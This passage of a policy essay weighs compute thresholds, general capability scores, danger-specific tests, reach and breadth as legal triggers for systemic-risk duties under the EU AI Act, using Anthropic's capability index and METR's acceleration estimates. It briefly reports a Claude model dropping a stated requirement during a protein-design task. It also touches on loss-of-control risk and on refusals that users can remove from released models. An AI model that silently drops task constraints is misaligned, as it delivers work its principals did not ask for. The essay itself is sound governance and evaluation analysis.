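Better algorithms have a similar effect. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in a year and about 3 × 10²⁴ in two, which is below the threshold. Meanwhile, companies with more chips train many unremarkable models above it. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss some capable ones.

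Some recent evidence of this comes from one company. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

Compute is still a good first filter. Caputo points out that the EU's AI Office has limited staff and needs a way to choose which models to examine, so the 10²⁵ figure will probably matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the Commerce Department was supposed to replace with a better definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

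### A general score or a capability profile

A general score reflects improvements that training compute does not, and it is fairly cheap to obtain. Krsteski and colleagues paid roughly $330 to run one model on one benchmark, so at that rate six benchmarks would cost about $2,000. A general score also suits the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models better than a compute figure does.

The score's link to harm is weaker. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference Anthropic calls statistically indistinguishable from zero. But Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and found it weaker at them than Mythos 5. A legal duty based on the overall score would treat the two models alike, even though Mythos 5 is better at breaking into computer systems.

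The two models also got different results in a small biology experiment. Anthropic gave each one 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 after dropping the requirement to avoid the similar protein, and another delivered nothing. The cybersecurity comparison is better evidence, because three runs are too few to establish a difference and Anthropic used an early version of Opus 5 in the biology experiment.

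A capability profile could show such differences if it had separate levels for cybersecurity and biology. It could also show whether a model meets the Act's criterion for breadth, which a general score cannot. But a profile requires more tests, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of domains. If a model had an independent 5% chance of a wrong result in each of ten domains, the chance of at least one wrong result would be about 40%. A single false pass could trigger a rule that applies as soon as a model passes in any one domain, whereas a rule based on the number of passes would tolerate some errors.

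### Tests of specific dangers

If a law is meant to address biological weapons or cyberattacks, the most direct approach is to test models for those risks. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, stresses that "high capability" does not necessarily mean "high risk", and that a model behind the leaders can still be dangerous. Vanschoren also helped write the proposal for a general score, and intends the score and the risk-specific tests to be used together.

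Vanschoren's scheme has two tiers. Every general-purpose model would first undergo cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed a capability threshold, show warning signs or are meant for high-risk uses would then undergo expensive tests for particular dangers. This is a sensible way to save money, but it would cover ESM3, the protein-design model, only if the regulator first classified that model as general-purpose.

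Safety tests are uneven in scope and maturity. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 sets of these tests, many of them very narrow, and describes cybersecurity testing as fairly mature but tests of manipulation and loss of control as early-stage.

Test scores depend on both what a model can do and what it will do when asked. A provider can make a model refuse dangerous requests without removing the underlying ability. If the provider then releases the model's parameters, users can often train the refusals away. A regulator that tests only the finished product could therefore greatly underestimate the danger. Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards because refusals would have lowered the scores. A regulator would need access to a similar version.

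Anthropic's results for that model show how hard it is to set a legal threshold using tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic reports that the model scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology, where experts averaged 0.221. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, narrowly passing the 0.80 mark. But when tested on designing DNA fragments that evade DNA order screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in reality. Human graders also disagreed, with two chemistry experts rating the model's help as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and a third rating it at zero.

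Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, so it applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. A company can do that voluntarily, but a regulator that imposes duties must be able to defend its decision in court.

Tests for dangerous capabilities can also saturate as quickly as general ones. Opus 5 exceeded Anthropic's human performance thresholds on all but two of its automated AI research tasks, so the company stopped relying on those tasks to show that a model was below its risk threshold. Vanschoren recommends updating safety benchmarks every six months, as proposed for capability benchmarks.

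### Reach

Some harms depend mainly on how many people use a model. If a chatbot gives seriously wrong medical advice to one user in a thousand, ten people get that advice when it has 10,000 users, and 10,000 people get it when it has 10 million. Its capability score would be the same in both cases.

Another study for the Joint Research Centre, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, proposes reach as a criterion for systemic risk. The study defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, according to the CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Providers would report their user numbers monthly unless they had only a few thousand users. Models that reach millions could face more oversight. Most companies already count their users, so reporting the numbers would cost little.

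Annex XIII of the AI Act already lists a model's reach among the criteria for designation. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

A model's reach, meaning how many people use it, is unknown until after release, and nobody can reliably count the users of a model that people download and run themselves. Reach is also irrelevant to rare disasters that a single malicious user could cause. It therefore makes sense as a separate trigger for legal duties, for harms such as bias and misinformation, but would be a poor substitute for measuring capability.

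### Whether breadth is dangerous in itself

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. People can control a system that lacks one of these and use it as a tool. A system with all three could do most of what people do without their help, and might escape their control.

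Aguirre proposes stricter rules for systems that are strong in more of the three properties. If a system is strong in one, the requirements would depend on its use. If it is strong in two, the developer would have to register it and demonstrate its safety before deployment. If it is strong in all three, the developer would also need approval before training. Aguirre would ban systems trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, so the ban depends on compute, not on a measure of generality.

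There are at least two reasons to think that breadth adds to risk. A legislature can't foresee every use of a broad model. And when a harmful project has many different steps, a broad model can help with more of them. Suppose a biological attack takes seven steps, and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all seven is 0.8% (0.5⁷). A narrow tool that raised the chance to 80% on four of the steps would raise the overall chance to 5% (0.8⁴ × 0.5³). A broad model that did the same for every step would raise it to 21% (0.8⁷).

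But the result is different if one step is the main obstacle. Suppose the attacker has a 1% chance of designing the pathogen and a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the other six steps. A narrow tool that raises the chance of success at the design step to 50% multiplies the overall chance by 50. A broad model that raises the chance at each of the other six steps to 80%, but doesn't help with the design, multiplies it by about 17. These figures are invented, but they show why a law that covers only broad models could miss the most dangerous model.

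Researchers disagree about whether current biological tools are that dangerous. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues think such a tool would have to affect the whole chain to add meaningfully to real-world risk, while Sandberg and Nelson argue mathematically that easing several steps is enough to raise the chance of success. The calculation above supports Sandberg and Nelson's arithmetic, but it can't show how much any real tool helps with any real step.

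General models may also be catching up with some narrow ones. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus's outer shell and asked which would assemble correctly. Using only reasoning, with no biological model or training data, Mythos 5.1 predicted this better than a simple application of ESM-2, a specialised protein model. An expert could use ESM-2 more skilfully, so the comparison doesn't show that protein models are obsolete. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 with ESM-2 as a tool, and a determined user could combine them too.

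Breadth is therefore a reasonable ground for stricter rules, but rules should not apply only to broad models. Under Aguirre's scheme, a regulator would at least consider a model that is strong in only one respect, whereas the AI Act's systemic-risk rules exclude every model that is not general-purpose. Aguirre's scheme would also require the regulator to measure autonomy, breadth and level separately.

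### How Anthropic has used a latent score

Anthropic's index is a rare case of a latent score contributing to a safety decision. The company's policy is to treat a model as reaching its threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automation. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it can attribute to AI.

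Anthropic introduced the index in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model. The company fits Epoch AI's formula to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It then plots its best models by date, draws one straight line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the index rose by 12 points a year before the breakpoint and 24 after it, the ratio would be 2.

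The ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Anthropic acknowledged that it had few benchmarks hard enough for the new model, and that a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the model's score. It nevertheless concluded that the threshold had not been crossed, for several reasons:

- Interviews with staff attributed the identifiable gains to human research. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it was least able to make public.
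- The index looked backwards. Any AI contribution to building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models.
- Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also depends on computing power. Anthropic estimated that the effect on overall progress was less than a doubling.
- Early claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself looked weaker after investigation.

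The index thus prompted questions but did not determine the outcome. Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's everyday experience that the model could not replace them, and was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

The way later system cards use the index deserves some caution. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0). Anthropic noted that this was above the historical trend but roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview, and so did not suggest further acceleration. But the threshold concerns a sustained doubling of the pace. If the pace doubles and stays there, each new model will be on the new trend, so new models have to be compared with the old trend.

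Outside reviewers were less sure that Anthropic was below its threshold. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and estimated that the index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

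METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, just below Anthropic's threshold. METR would not be surprised if the pace had tripled, in which case AI alone would have raised it to 2.6 times the old rate, well above the threshold. The index can help estimate the overall pace, but the 80% is a judgement based on other evidence.

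Much of that evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

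Anthropic's public and private wording also differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its public report in August said the acceleration was "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version said it was plausibly above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic again decided that a new model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls such decisions "a function of vibes", although Mowshowitz thinks most of them turn out well.

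The company that builds the models also chooses the benchmarks, fits the index, sets the threshold and decides what the public can see. A regulator could use the same statistics, but it would need to make those choices itself.

### Four legal roles for a score

The strongest role for a generality measure would be as an *automatic trigger*. This role requires the best evidence, because nobody examines the individual model before the duties apply. Providers must be able to reproduce the result, the tests must work in the same way for different kinds of model, and nearly every model must stay on the same side of the threshold under any reasonable choice of benchmarks. The 2025 proposal fails this last condition for most of the models closest to its threshold. Under the AI Act, even training compute, which is far easier to verify than generality, creates only a presumption.

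A *rebuttable presumption* can tolerate more errors. Article 52 of the Act already lets a provider argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, even though it meets the condition for high-impact capabilities. A high generality score could create a separate presumption, and a provider could use a low score to help rebut the presumption based on compute. If a provider relies on a low score, the regulator should run the tests itself.

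To justify a presumption, the regulator should know how often a full assessment confirms it. The regulator could fully assess a random sample of models above the threshold and a few below it. If the assessments confirmed the presumption for 16 of 20 models above the threshold, the rate would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would be about 56% to 94%. Nobody seems to have done this check for a general-factor score, so a presumption based on one would be premature.

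A generality score is already good enough to serve as one item of evidence for designation. In their note to Vanschoren's study, the Joint Research Centre's editors link compute to the presumption in Article 51(2), and benchmarks, safety tests and reach to Article 51(1) and Annex XIII. Under that annex, the Commission must consider benchmarks, including "the number of tasks without additional training" and the model's "level of autonomy". For this use, the score only has to be relevant and be reported with its settings, margin of error and results on each benchmark, so that the provider can challenge it.

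This role would help most with distilled and reasoning models that are below the compute threshold. A high general score would be a reason to test a model for dangers, and the Commission could then decide based on all the evidence. Using the score this way would not close the gap for narrow biological models, even though, as Qureshi and colleagues point out, Annex XIII names biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider.

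The last role is as an *early-warning statistic*, which tracks the whole field or one company over time and imposes no duties by itself. It can be useful even if individual scores contain errors, provided that the benchmarks and scoring stay consistent, but it must cover enough models to distinguish a new trend from noise. Anthropic estimates that its index rose by about 13.6 points a year before Mythos Preview. Suppose each model's score has an independent standard error of 2.5 points, roughly what Anthropic's intervals imply. With three models spread evenly over six months, the standard error of the slope is about 7 points a year, so even if the rate of increase doubled, it would be only about 1.9 standard errors above the old rate. With five models spread evenly over a year, the doubled rate would be about 4.3 standard errors above the old one.

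The regulator should also choose its test for acceleration before it sees the data, because Anthropic's ratio was more than twice as high at one breakpoint as at another. Epoch AI's study of whether progress has accelerated compares seven trend shapes, including a straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and an exponential curve. The regulator could raise the alarm only if several of these agreed. It should also announce in advance what the alarm will lead to, such as an outside review within a month, so that a company can't decide what the number means after seeing it.
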